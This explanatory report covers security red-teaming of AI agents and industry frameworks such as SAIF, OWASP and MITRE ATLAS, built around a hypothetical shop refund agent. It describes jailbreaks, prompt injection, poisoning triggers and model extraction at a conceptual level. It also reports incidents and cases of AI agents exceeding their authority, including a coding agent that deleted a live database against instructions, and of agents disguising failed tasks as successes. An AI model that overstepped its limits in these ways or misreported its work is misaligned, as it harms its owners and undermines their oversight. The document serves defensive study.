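# Security red-teaming of AI systems and industry secure-AI frameworks: what is tested, who tests it, and how to judge coverage

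## What security red-teaming of AI is

Security red-teaming of AI means attacking an AI system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses that a real attacker could use. Developers of large AI models do this before a release. Businesses that build products on those models do it themselves, or pay outsiders to, before customers use the products. Secure-AI frameworks, such as Google's SAIF, are published schemes that list the risks to AI systems and the defences against them.

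A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads customers' e-mail, looks up orders in a database and grants refunds of up to $200. Its *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output, in this case text into text. The model cannot issue refunds on its own, so the shop, which probably rents it from a developer, has written instructions for it and connected it to the mailbox, the order database and the payment software. Each connection is a *tool*, which the model uses by writing a request in an agreed format for ordinary software to carry out. The AI *system* consists of the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, software and users. An *agent* is a system that takes actions through tools.

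How well a rule withstands attack depends on where the system enforces it. A cleverly written e-mail may get the model to disregard a shop's $200 limit if that limit appears only in the model's instructions, but the wording makes no difference if the payment software checks the amount. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the software makes that check.

### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

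The shop's model receives its instructions and the customer's e-mail as one continuous text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the security problems of language-model applications to this shared channel. Anyone who can supply data to the model can try to include instructions in it.

Engineers have faced this problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could send the network commands by whistling into the handset. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that this ended when a 1980s signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel. Programmers prevent SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, in a similar way. They mark the typed text as data so that the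 database never executes it.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such cure. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no internal separation between data and instructions. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its owner's instructions or by marking outside text as such. David C doubts that these measures will ever prevent attacks completely, and advises builders to limit what a deceived model can do. One rule of thumb in the post is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Applied strictly, this would take the refund tool away from the shop's agent, since a stranger who writes to the support address has no power to grant refunds. Many owners will not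 want to go that far, and a test is then most useful for measuring how much damage the weakness allows, since its existence can more or less be assumed.

Test results are also hard to repeat. Most systems pick each next token partly at random, so the same e-mail can get a refusal on one try and a refund on the next. If an attack works on 2% of tries, a tester who sends the e-mail once has a 98% chance of missing the weakness. An attacker who sends it fifty times has a chance of 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, about 64%, of getting at least one refund, if the tries are independent.

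Repairs also work differently. An ordinary vulnerability usually comes from a specific mistake, such as an unchecked input, and a small code change fixes it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that models fail in ways people do not predict, that the cause is hard to find inside a network whose workings people cannot read, and that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. They suggest reporting such a weakness as a class, with each attack as an instance of it. If the shop's developer blocks only the e-mail quoted in the test report, other attacks in the same class remain possible.

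### The classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. The goal may be to disrupt the service, make it misbehave, obtain private information or get round restrictions on its use. The attacker may control the training data, the queries, the documents the model reads or the model itself. Six classes of attack matter for a system like the shop's.

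- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The attacker gains forbidden output: the shop's agent might draft a scam letter, say, with the shop paying for the computing.
- In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker uses the system as any user would and writes text that overrides the instructions of the people who built it. The gain may be a refund that the shop's policy rules out, or a look at the hidden instructions themselves.
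- In *indirect prompt injection*, the text sits in content that the model reads in the course of a task, such as a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system at all. The attacker gains the use of the agent's permissions, often at the expense of the person the agent is working for.
- *Poisoning* means planting false or malicious material in the data that trains a model, or in the reference documents that a system consults. It gives the attacker lasting influence, such as a trigger phrase that switches off a model's refusals, or a forged returns policy that the shop's agent applies to everyone.
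- *Extraction* means querying a model until it reveals something its owner meant to keep, which can be personal details from the training data, documents in its current context or facts about the network itself. The attacker gains private data or trade secrets, and in some cases part of the model.
- *Ordinary software flaws* in the code around the model include outdated components and passwords left in the source code. They can give an attacker the server or the database without any trick on the model, and Microsoft's AI red team found one in a video-processing AI application, where an outdated component could have let an intruder gain higher privileges.

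The categories in this list overlap. A customer's e-mail with planted instructions is direct injection if the customer counts as the agent's user, and indirect injection if the shop is the user and the e-mail is outside content. The second reading is the usual one. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lists e-mails, websites and code repositories as carriers of indirect injection, which it also calls "agent hijacking". Jailbreaks and direct injection also overlap, since both come from the person using the model, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. A test report that gives a figure for "prompt injection" should therefore include who wrote the text and where the model encountered it.

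Attackers take the easiest way in and combine classes freely. Sinha and colleagues stress that individually secure components can be vulnerable together, and that a secure system can contain an insecure model if the right controls surround it. For example, the shop's order database might return any order whose number the agent supplies, without checking who made the request. This is harmless as long as the agent looks up only the sender's own orders. But a stranger could send an e-mail with injected instructions that make the agent look up other customers' orders and reveal their addresses.

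### Four activities under one name

The term "AI red-teaming" is now so broad that, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes, its automated forms are hard to tell apart from benchmarking. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of attack prompts. They found that a practitioner's discipline shapes whether they treat red-teaming as exploration or as classification. A buyer who asks only for "a red team" could receive any of four things.

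**A red-team engagement** tests whether an adversary could achieve a stated aim. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. For the shop, the aim might be to get money out or to read other customers' orders, and the testers would choose their own route. Programs can do part of the attacking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes the attacks, the system under test responds, and another model judges whether the attack worked.

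**A penetration test** checks which of a system's security features a tester can get past. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven definitions, most of which describe some version of skilled people trying to defeat a system's protections, often under set constraints. *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), from 7ASecurity, a firm that sells security tests, distinguishes penetration testing, which looks for every possible vulnerability, from red teaming, which simulates one targeted attack to see whether the defenders notice and respond. That is a reasonable rule for a buyer, though not all seven NIST definitions would support it.

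*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes connecting red-teaming and penetration testing by setting a condition for when a red-team scenario counts as a penetration-test finding. The tester must show a feasible way for an attacker to influence the model, and must connect the resulting behaviour to a failure of something the system is meant to do. Getting the shop's agent to refund someone who never bought anything would qualify, but getting it to write a rude poem would not.

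Computer-security red teams and AI red teams have mostly worked separately so far. In the review of 168 papers that Sinha and colleagues draw on, none of the 69 about computer-security red teams recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 about AI red teams reported planning an engagement beforehand or scanning the target for conventional flaws. Some specialists want to keep the two fields separate, with dedicated bug bounties and disclosure centres for AI, because they fear that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing fast. For the shop, at least, separation seems like a mistake, because the money leaves through the payment software however the attacker got in.

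**A benchmark** measures how a system performs on a fixed set of tasks or attacks. It is easy to repeat, and using the same set for every system allows comparison. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues describe a month-long public contest they organised to attack agents running on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million injection attempts and achieved more than 60,000 policy violations, roughly one for every thirty attempts. The researchers then used the results to build a benchmark, on which attacks succeeded against all the tested agents at rates near 100%. Contest participants could invent attacks and change them when they failed, whereas the benchmark contains a fixed set of the attacks they found. A developer can later train a model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against someone who writes new ones.

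**A capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, for example whether it can break into computers. Here the model is the possible attacker, while in the other three it is the target or part of the target. Companies can use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They also warn that these tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

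A model's capabilities and its resistance to attack are related, because what an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on the abilities it unlocks. But a result about one is weak evidence about the other. A model that is very bad at hacking may still pay out refunds to anyone who asks in the right way. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often test both. Microsoft's red team tests products for security flaws and has also probed a model for risky powers of persuasion, and some outside firms sell both attacks on models and tests of models' own ability to attack. Official guidance tends to keep the two separate. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers evaluations of models and expressly excludes red-team testing of safeguards.

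None of the four shows what happens when ordinary people use a system for ordinary purposes. NIST's ARIA programme covers this separately through field testing with human users, which GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes alongside model testing and red-teaming.

Two terms recur wherever people report on attacks. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that a judge, human or program, counts as successful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) writes it as

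$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{confirmed jailbreaks}}{\text{total attempts}} \times 100\%$$

and confirms a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges rule the output harmful, so the figure depends on the judges as well as on the model. *Coverage* is how much of what could go wrong a test examined, and how thoroughly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the ideal as a view of a system's entire "harm surface", and no engagement with a budget and an end date will get that far.

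### From war games to agents

The name comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union, and to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set red teams on classified computer systems. The paper argues that the original exercise was broader than today's search for flaws in models, because it also questioned plans before they were carried out. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The practice went public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages to models from eight developers, by the organisers' count in Business Wire's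 *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, said the event had shown that outside red-teaming could work for AI at scale. The targets at DEF CON were chatbots, as most still were in September 2024, when the security company Gray Swan opened its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking models. The top scorer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The relaunched Arena of October 2026 offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections against agents. According to Fredrikson, models have become much harder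 to break since the first contest and attacks on agents take far more technical skill to set up, so fewer people are now both able and willing to try.

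## How company frameworks organise the defence of AI systems

A red team looks for holes in defences that other people chose, and secure-AI frameworks help those people choose them. In these frameworks, a *control* is a single defensive measure, such as limiting what an agent may do. Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. Google's *Why SAIF?* presents it as a public version of the framework the company uses for its own AI. Hansen (2025), speaking for Google, similarly told a US House committee that SAIF governs how the company builds controls into its systems.

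### Six elements

At its most general, SAIF consists of six "core elements", which Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* explains for organisations that want to adopt them.

1. *Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem.* Apply the protections the organisation already has, such as access control and encryption, to its AI, then look for gaps.
2. *Extend detection and response.* Watch for attacks on AI systems and prepare for incidents that their output may cause.
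3. *Automate defences.* Use AI to speed up slow defensive work, with people making the important decisions.
4. *Harmonise platform-level controls.* Keep the number of tools and frameworks small, because overlapping ones add cost and complexity.
5. *Adapt controls.* Run red-team exercises, follow new kinds of attack and feed the findings back into the defences.
6. *Contextualise AI system risks in surrounding business processes.* Keep an inventory of models, and judge each by what the business uses it for and who is responsible for it.

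The six elements can be tackled in any order, but Google wants three things done first: working out what the AI is for, assembling a team that includes legal and privacy staff as well as engineers, and teaching that team the basics of AI. Most of the framework extends ordinary corporate security to AI systems. The online shop with the refund agent could make progress on all six elements and still not know whether a stranger's e-mail can make the agent pay out money.

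### The Risk Map

Google's Risk Map (*SAIF Map*) is more specific and divides an AI system into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The lower half shows how a model is made and concerns *model creators*, who train or fine-tune models. The upper half shows how a model reaches users inside a product and concerns *model consumers*, who build on models. The shop is a consumer while it rents its model, but it would also become a creator if it fine-tuned that model on old support e-mails.

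Google's *Risks* names 15 risks and assigns each to whoever can put the relevant controls in place.

| Who can act | Risks |
|---|---|
| Creators only | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; model source tampering (altering a model's code or trained parameters); excessive data handling (keeping or using people's data beyond what policy allows) |
| Creators and consumers | Model exfiltration (theft of the model); model deployment tampering (altering the software that runs it); prompt injection; model evasion (small changes to an input that produce a wrong answer); sensitive data disclosure; inferred sensitive data (working out private facts about someone) |
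| Consumers only | Denial of ML service (overloading the system); model reverse engineering (copying a model from its answers); insecure integrated component (a flaw in connected software); insecure model output (passing output on unchecked); rogue actions (an agent doing things its user did not intend) |

The shop can therefore act on 11 of the 15 risks, including five that no one else will address. It can only question its supplier about the remaining four.

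The division is less exact than it looks. Google assigns excessive data handling to creators alone, but the shop stores customers' e-mails and the agent's logs. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Beanish tell businesses in this position that they too must manage their users' data lawfully. The shop would be wrong to drop the risk from its list just because Google assigns it to creators.

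Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of the same material, gives three locations for each risk: where it enters the system, where someone can encounter it, and where an organisation can reduce it. These locations often differ, so a tester who finds bad behaviour has not necessarily found the place to fix it. For example, data may be poisoned before anyone collects it and the effect may appear only in the finished model's behaviour, while the best defence is to clean the data before training.

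Curry and Beanish list 24 controls, 16 of which belong to the four areas of the map. The other eight cover assurance (checking that defences work) and governance (policies and responsibilities). Google wants everyone to apply these eight to every risk.

### Two risks from source to control

Google classes prompt injection as a risk inherent in AI models and defines it broadly enough to include jailbreaks. The risk appears when the model handles input, and Google's three controls against it are screening inputs, training and testing the model against attacks, and screening outputs. The developer does most of the training, and both the developer and the shop can screen inputs and outputs.

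Those controls make a successful injection less likely, but none of them limits a refund. The controls that limit the damage are listed under another heading, rogue actions.

That risk enters the system when somebody connects a model to tools, which in this case was the shop's decision. Google's controls are to give the agent as few permissions as possible, to require the user's approval for actions that change data or are taken on the user's behalf, and to check the model's output before anything acts on it. Google's *Focus on Agents* adds a log of what the agent did and why. The consumer, here the shop, is responsible for all of these controls. If an e-mail causes the agent to issue an improper refund, the developer shares responsibility for the injection, but only the shop could have stopped the payment. An owner who looks up only "prompt injection" in the list will miss these controls,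 which are the more dependable half of the defence.

Rogue actions can happen without an attacker. An agent told to "email Mike" may pick the wrong Mike and send him private information. When there is an attack, the rogue action can come long after the agent reads the malicious instruction. Google describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that tells the agent to open the front door when the user later says some unrelated word. A tester who reads only the agent's immediate reply would wrongly record that the attack had failed.

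### Google's rules for agents

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, propose three rules. The first is that every agent must have known human controllers. The system must be able to tell their instructions from all other input, and must ask them before it does anything critical or irreversible. For the shop, the controller has to be someone on the staff. A customer who writes in is also using the agent, but if the customer's own confirmation were enough to release a refund, a thief could approve their own.

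The second rule is that an agent's powers must have limits. Security engineers have long given programs only the permissions they need, a principle called least privilege. Díaz and colleagues also want the permissions to change with the task. For example, an agent answering a question about delivery times does not need the refund tool then, even if it needs it for the next e-mail.

The third rule is that people must be able to observe an agent's actions and, where feasible, how it planned them. This requires logging the inputs, the tools the agent used, the values it passed to them and the results. It also requires labelling each available action in advance, for instance as one that only reads data or one that changes something.

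A government institute's longer list covers similar ground. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, human oversight, adversarial resilience, and stability when several agents interact. Díaz and colleagues treat testing as support for the defences and do not make it a separate rule.

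They argue for combining two kinds of defence because each has failings. One is a *policy engine*, ordinary software outside the model that checks every action the agent requests before it is carried out. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500. Clever wording can't get around such a rule, and a tester can verify it exactly. But somebody has to write rules for every action, and a fixed rule takes little account of context. For example, an agent that has read a document should send an e-mail if the user asked for a summary to go to a colleague, but not if the instruction came from text planted in the document.

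The other kind of defence relies on a model's judgement. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, add a smaller *guard model* that classifies inputs or outputs as suspicious, or have a model predict whether a plan will end badly. These defences can take context into account, but they can fail against new attacks and in ways nobody predicted. Díaz and colleagues therefore consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. ekr (2026) states more bluntly, in the independent draft *AI Security Policy*, that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely.

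Some invented numbers show why the combination makes sense for the shop. Suppose attacks get past the model-based defences on 1% of attempts, and the payment software caps each refund at $200. A thousand attempts would then cost the shop, on average, no more than

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$200 = \$2{,}000.$$

Better judgement by the models lowers the 1%, and a tighter limit lowers the $200. Neither change limits the number of attempts, so the shop would also want a cap on total refunds per day. The argument is weaker for leaks of information. A dollar limit doesn't apply to a customer's address, and whether the agent may reveal it depends on who is asking. A fixed rule can still help, but only if the system can reliably identify the asker.

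### Red-teaming within SAIF

Red-teaming appears in SAIF's fifth core element and again among its assurance controls, which make it a task for both creators and consumers. SAIF also has a control called "adversarial training and testing", which aims to make the model itself more robust. A shop that rents a well-trained model benefits from that control, but the shop's own system has not been red-teamed until someone attacks its mailbox, database and payment software together.

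*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) describes how Google divides the work among four groups, one of which is the red team. Threat-intelligence staff study real attackers' methods, which the red team turns into exercises. A vulnerability-management group scans continually for known flaws, so that the red team can focus on finding new ones, and builds automatic tests for those the red team finds. A detection-and-response group tries to notice and stop the red team's attacks, so the exercises test this group as well as the systems' defences.

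Grzelak and colleagues consider red teams even more important for AI than for ordinary code, partly because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. They add that testing a sample of inputs cannot rule out a successful malicious input outside that sample. They advise attacking the whole product in a realistic simulated environment, including in-house tools for preparing training data, which are often poorly protected. If a second model judges the results, an attack may reach the judge through the output of the model under test.

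Google's way of organising its testing is reasonable for a company with four such groups, but it does not establish how often the controls held. A small company will probably have none of these groups and can hire people for only some of the work. It should at least turn each finding into a test and have someone rerun it after the next change.

### From Google to an industry coalition

*Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced on 18 July that Google was joining other companies in a forum for AI security. Adkins and Venables argued that putting any industry framework into practice takes close collaboration and a place to do it. CoSAI's founding members included Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and PayPal. It is a project of OASIS Open, a consortium that develops technical standards.

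A year later, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (16 September 2025) announced that Google had donated data from the framework, including the Risk Map. CoSAI now develops that map under its own name, but Google has kept publishing SAIF, so there are two current editions. Google's still has 15 risks and two roles, plus the extension for agents that is part of what Curry and Beanish call SAIF 2.0. CoSAI's edition has seven roles, such as model provider and application developer, and records both who owns a control and whom a risk affects.

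The longer list of roles fixes a weakness in Google's scheme. If the shop hired a contractor to build its agent and another firm to host it, Google would call all three of them consumers, and each could assume that another was setting the agent's permissions. CoSAI (2026) also lists a separate framework for sharing responsibility, published in May 2026. The coalition has more than 45 partners, according to CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, including competitors such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. A test report that refers to "the SAIF risks" should state which edition it used.

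### How other companies divide the problem

Databricks, a data-software company, first published its AI Security Framework in 2024. Like SAIF, the framework starts from the parts of a system, but it divides them more finely. It follows data from its raw form through preparation and training to the running model, and lists risks and controls for each stage. This suits companies that train models on their own data, but much of it would be irrelevant to the shop.

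Amazon Web Services organises its 2023 Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix around who is responsible for securing what. The matrix has five "scopes", which run from employees using a public AI service to a company training its own model. The more a company builds, the more it has to secure. The shop, which has its own application on a rented model, falls in the middle scope. The matrix is more useful for negotiating with a supplier than for deciding what to attack.

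Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* is more useful for that purpose. The company sorts problems by the attacker's goal and by how agents fail. The second version of its taxonomy, from 2026, merges prompt injection and jailbreaks into one category, "goal hijacking", because the line between them was hard to draw and the overlap made detection less reliable. A new category, "agentic autonomy failures", covers agents that go wrong without any identifiable outside instruction. They may exceed their authority, drift towards a different goal, or make a failed task look successful. For borderline cases, Cisco has also written detailed specifications that a model can apply to the whole record of an agent's actions.

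If the shop's agent pays a $2,000 refund that it should not have paid, SAIF classes the payment as a rogue action whatever the cause. Cisco's scheme classes it as goal hijacking if a sentence in the customer's e-mail caused it, and as excessive agency if the agent exceeded its authority unprompted. The distinction matters when planning tests, because sending malicious e-mails can reveal goal hijacking, but excessive agency may appear only in long runs of ordinary work with no attacker present. The same limit in the payment software would have stopped the refund in either case.

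### SAIF applied to the shop's agent

In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone compare three systems that are all open to prompt injection: an internal assistant for new employees, a public chatbot, and a support agent that cancels orders and makes replacement purchases. The risk rises from one to the next because of who can reach the system and what it can do. They warn security staff against focusing on a fashionable threat without asking what the system is for.

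The SAIF entries most relevant to the shop lead to tests like these, which testers would run using made-up customers and accounts with no real money.

| Risk | Control | Test that would show the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Screening of e-mails; a model trained to ignore planted instructions | Send many e-mails with planted instructions, repeat each one, and adapt them to the filter. Count how often the agent's actions change. |
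| Rogue actions | Payment software enforces $200 per refund and a daily total | Send requests straight to the payment software, just over each limit and split into small amounts. It must refuse every one that breaks a limit. |
| Rogue actions | A staff member approves unusual refunds | Trigger such a refund. No money may move before approval, and the approval screen must show the true amount and recipient. |
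| Sensitive data disclosure | Order look-ups run with the rights of the customer who wrote | As one test customer, get the agent to request another's order. The database must refuse. |
| Insecure model output | Software removes unsafe links and images from replies | Have the agent produce such content. Check what arrives in the customer's mailbox and whether any data left with it. |
| Rogue actions | Log of inputs, tool use and results | Give the log of a test attack to someone who did not run it. They should be able to trace the refund to the e-mail. |

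The fourth control depends on which identity an agent uses to reach a database, a design choice that Curry and Beanish explain. The agent can use its own identity, which is acceptable if all its users have the same rights, or it can pass on the identity of the user it is serving. The shop's agent needs to pass on the customer's identity because each customer may see only their own orders.

An ordinary software tester can test the refund limit by bypassing the model, which gives a pass or a fail for each rule. Testing the screening gives a rate instead, which will change as attackers learn.

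### A listed control and a working control

A company can have every control on the list and still be easy to attack. For example, a filter that checks for word-for-word repetition of training data counts as output screening, but Google cites a study which found that such filters may not be enough to stop a model disclosing that data. Cisco describes a clearer failure from July 2025, when an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. People had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, but evidently nothing in its permissions prevented it from making them.

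Self-assessment cannot detect this kind of gap. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has 13 questions, such as whether an organisation has "robust" access controls, and sorts the 15 risks into those that are relevant and those the organisation has mitigated. The result depends on the owner's answers, and an owner who misunderstands the system will answer wrongly in good faith. The last of the seven questions in Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is whether the owner has tested how the agent handles prompt injection. An owner whose agent failed every such test could truthfully answer yes. Google presents both questionnaires as a way to start conversations and advises users to consult a security professional. They are useful for that, but the resulting report does not give a buyer evidence that a system is secure.

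The companies behind these frameworks also have something to sell. Curry and Beanish go through SAIF control by control and name the Google Cloud products that help implement each one. For screening, they suggest Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses. For red-teaming, they suggest an assessment by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and a "virtual red teaming" product that simulates attacks on a digital copy of a customer's cloud set-up. The simulation might find a badly protected order database but would not show how the agent reacts to a planted instruction. Google Cloud also sells consulting on SAIF.

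This is a reason to watch the emphasis more than to distrust the content. The advice on limiting an agent's powers takes little effort to follow and would be sound from anyone. Díaz and colleagues also play down one thing their employer sells when they write that model-based filters cannot protect critical actions on their own. But a guide built around products is naturally most useful where products exist. Curry and Beanish acknowledge that the application's developer is mainly responsible for user approval, which is one of the most important controls for the shop.

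Google has good reasons for keeping SAIF general. The guide to the six elements explains that the necessary controls vary with the use, the system and its surroundings. For example, a model that takes input from the public needs different protection from one that trades stocks. Chuvakin and Stone call SAIF an "umbrella framework", whose elements an organisation can match to other schemes it already follows, such as NIST's. Google Cloud describes the controls as "technology-agnostic", so a company can apply them without using Google's cloud. A framework that set a $200 refund limit for everyone would not suit a furniture shop. But because SAIF is general, it can recommend restricting an agent's permissions but cannot supply the exact limits, the list of forbidden actions or the result that counts as a failure. The system's owner has to write those down before a tester can check them.

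## Threat lists, standards and laws that call for testing

Security specialists publish threat lists, catalogues of controls and step-by-step testing procedures that an owner can use to write a test plan, and most are free. A threat list helps an owner think of what could go wrong. A catalogue of controls covers what should be in place to prevent it, and a testing procedure describes how to find out whether those controls work. Most of these documents let the tester decide how thoroughly to test. Firms that sell tests often cite all three kinds together. KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing*, for instance, names five sources of guidance in one sentence, which a buyer could easily mistake for five sets of obligations.

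### OWASP's list for language-model applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, has published a top ten of risks to web applications since 2003. In 2023 it added a top ten for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the third and current edition of this second list on 3 August 2026.

| Entry in 2026 | Place in 2025 | What it could mean for the online shop |
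|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | A customer's e-mail gets the agent to pay an improper refund |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | The agent can pay refunds of any size, though its job needs no more than $200 |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | A component from an outside supplier contains malicious code |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false examples in the old e-mails used for fine-tuning |
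| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | One e-mail sets off hundreds of costly calls to the model |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | The agent invents a returns policy and acts on it |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7 (as "system prompt leakage") | A customer extracts the agent's instructions and its list of tools |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index for looking up help documents returns a confidential file |
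| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | The shop's website runs code that the model wrote in a reply |

The ranking comes mainly from a vote among practitioners. In 2026 the project's leaders checked that vote against recorded incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the leaders feared that one noisy year of data might otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of specialists.

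The two sources disagree about prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. Another possible explanation is that vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers share, so an attack on an agent one company built for itself would rarely appear in them.

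Kroll's *AI Security Testing Services* reports that 92% of the firm's AI assessments found a prompt-injection vulnerability, and that 80% of those vulnerabilities were high or medium risk. Kroll sells such tests, and its clients are not a random sample, but with a figure this high the weakness is probably not rare. The figure does not show how often criminals exploit it.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti, which sells security software, explains that a model's wrong answer can now trigger a wrong action in another program, even with no attacker involved. Promptfoo, a maker of red-teaming software, notes that Air Canada was held legally responsible for advice its chatbot gave a customer. A red team that looks only for ways an attacker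 could get in may miss this kind of failure.

The list gives attack scenarios and defences for each entry. Testers can turn these into tests, but the list is not a testing procedure. The 2025 edition recommended regular penetration tests as one defence against prompt injection but did not set a number of attempts. The 2026 edition's main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Larry Maccherone, a software executive interviewed by ReversingLabs, worries that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps. Maccherone argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new on every run, and that detecting and correcting failures quickly would work better. This warning applies more to approval steps than to fixed limits such as the shop's refund cap.

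### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, labelled "2026", and still presented it as current in early December 2026 (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 people contributed to it. OWASP (2025) announced at the release that a review board had then evaluated the draft, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

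According to Invicti, the first list covers a model as a component inside an application, and the second covers a model as an actor that uses tools, keeps a memory between sessions and triggers further events. The shop's agent falls under both. Entries on the second list include tool misuse, abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and goal hijacking. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that some of these have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. Covering the second list therefore requires tests that run over several exchanges.

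Companies with products to sell help fund OWASP's work. OWASP (2026) welcomed four new sponsors in September, including the security firms F5 and WitnessAI, and OWASP (2026) had earlier named five former sponsors acquired by larger security companies. Nothing suggests that a sponsor has paid for a ranking. A more likely bias is that people who attack and defend systems for a living may vote for the problems they meet at work, which would fit the low vote for misinformation.

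### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. ATLAS is organised by the stages of an attack. Its 16 *tactics* are an attacker's aims, such as gaining access to a model or stealing data, and its *techniques* are the ways to achieve them.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a case study from 2020 that shows how techniques combine. Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that handled requests for cloud computing resources. The testers queried the model until they could build a working copy, then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly. Without touching the real model's code, they used those inputs to make it approve requests it should have denied.

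Each technique carries a label for the evidence behind it, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines:

- *Feasible*: it has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

MITRE is stricter with ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Contribute* rules out techniques that have appeared only in laboratories or red-team exercises. The lower bar for ATLAS is sensible in a young field, where requiring evidence of real attacks would leave the catalogue with few entries. But a technique's presence in ATLAS doesn't prove that criminals use it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July release, lists collecting an organisation's public models and data as realized, but searching its journal articles for clues as only feasible. A buyer with money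 for only a short test could reasonably start with the realized techniques.

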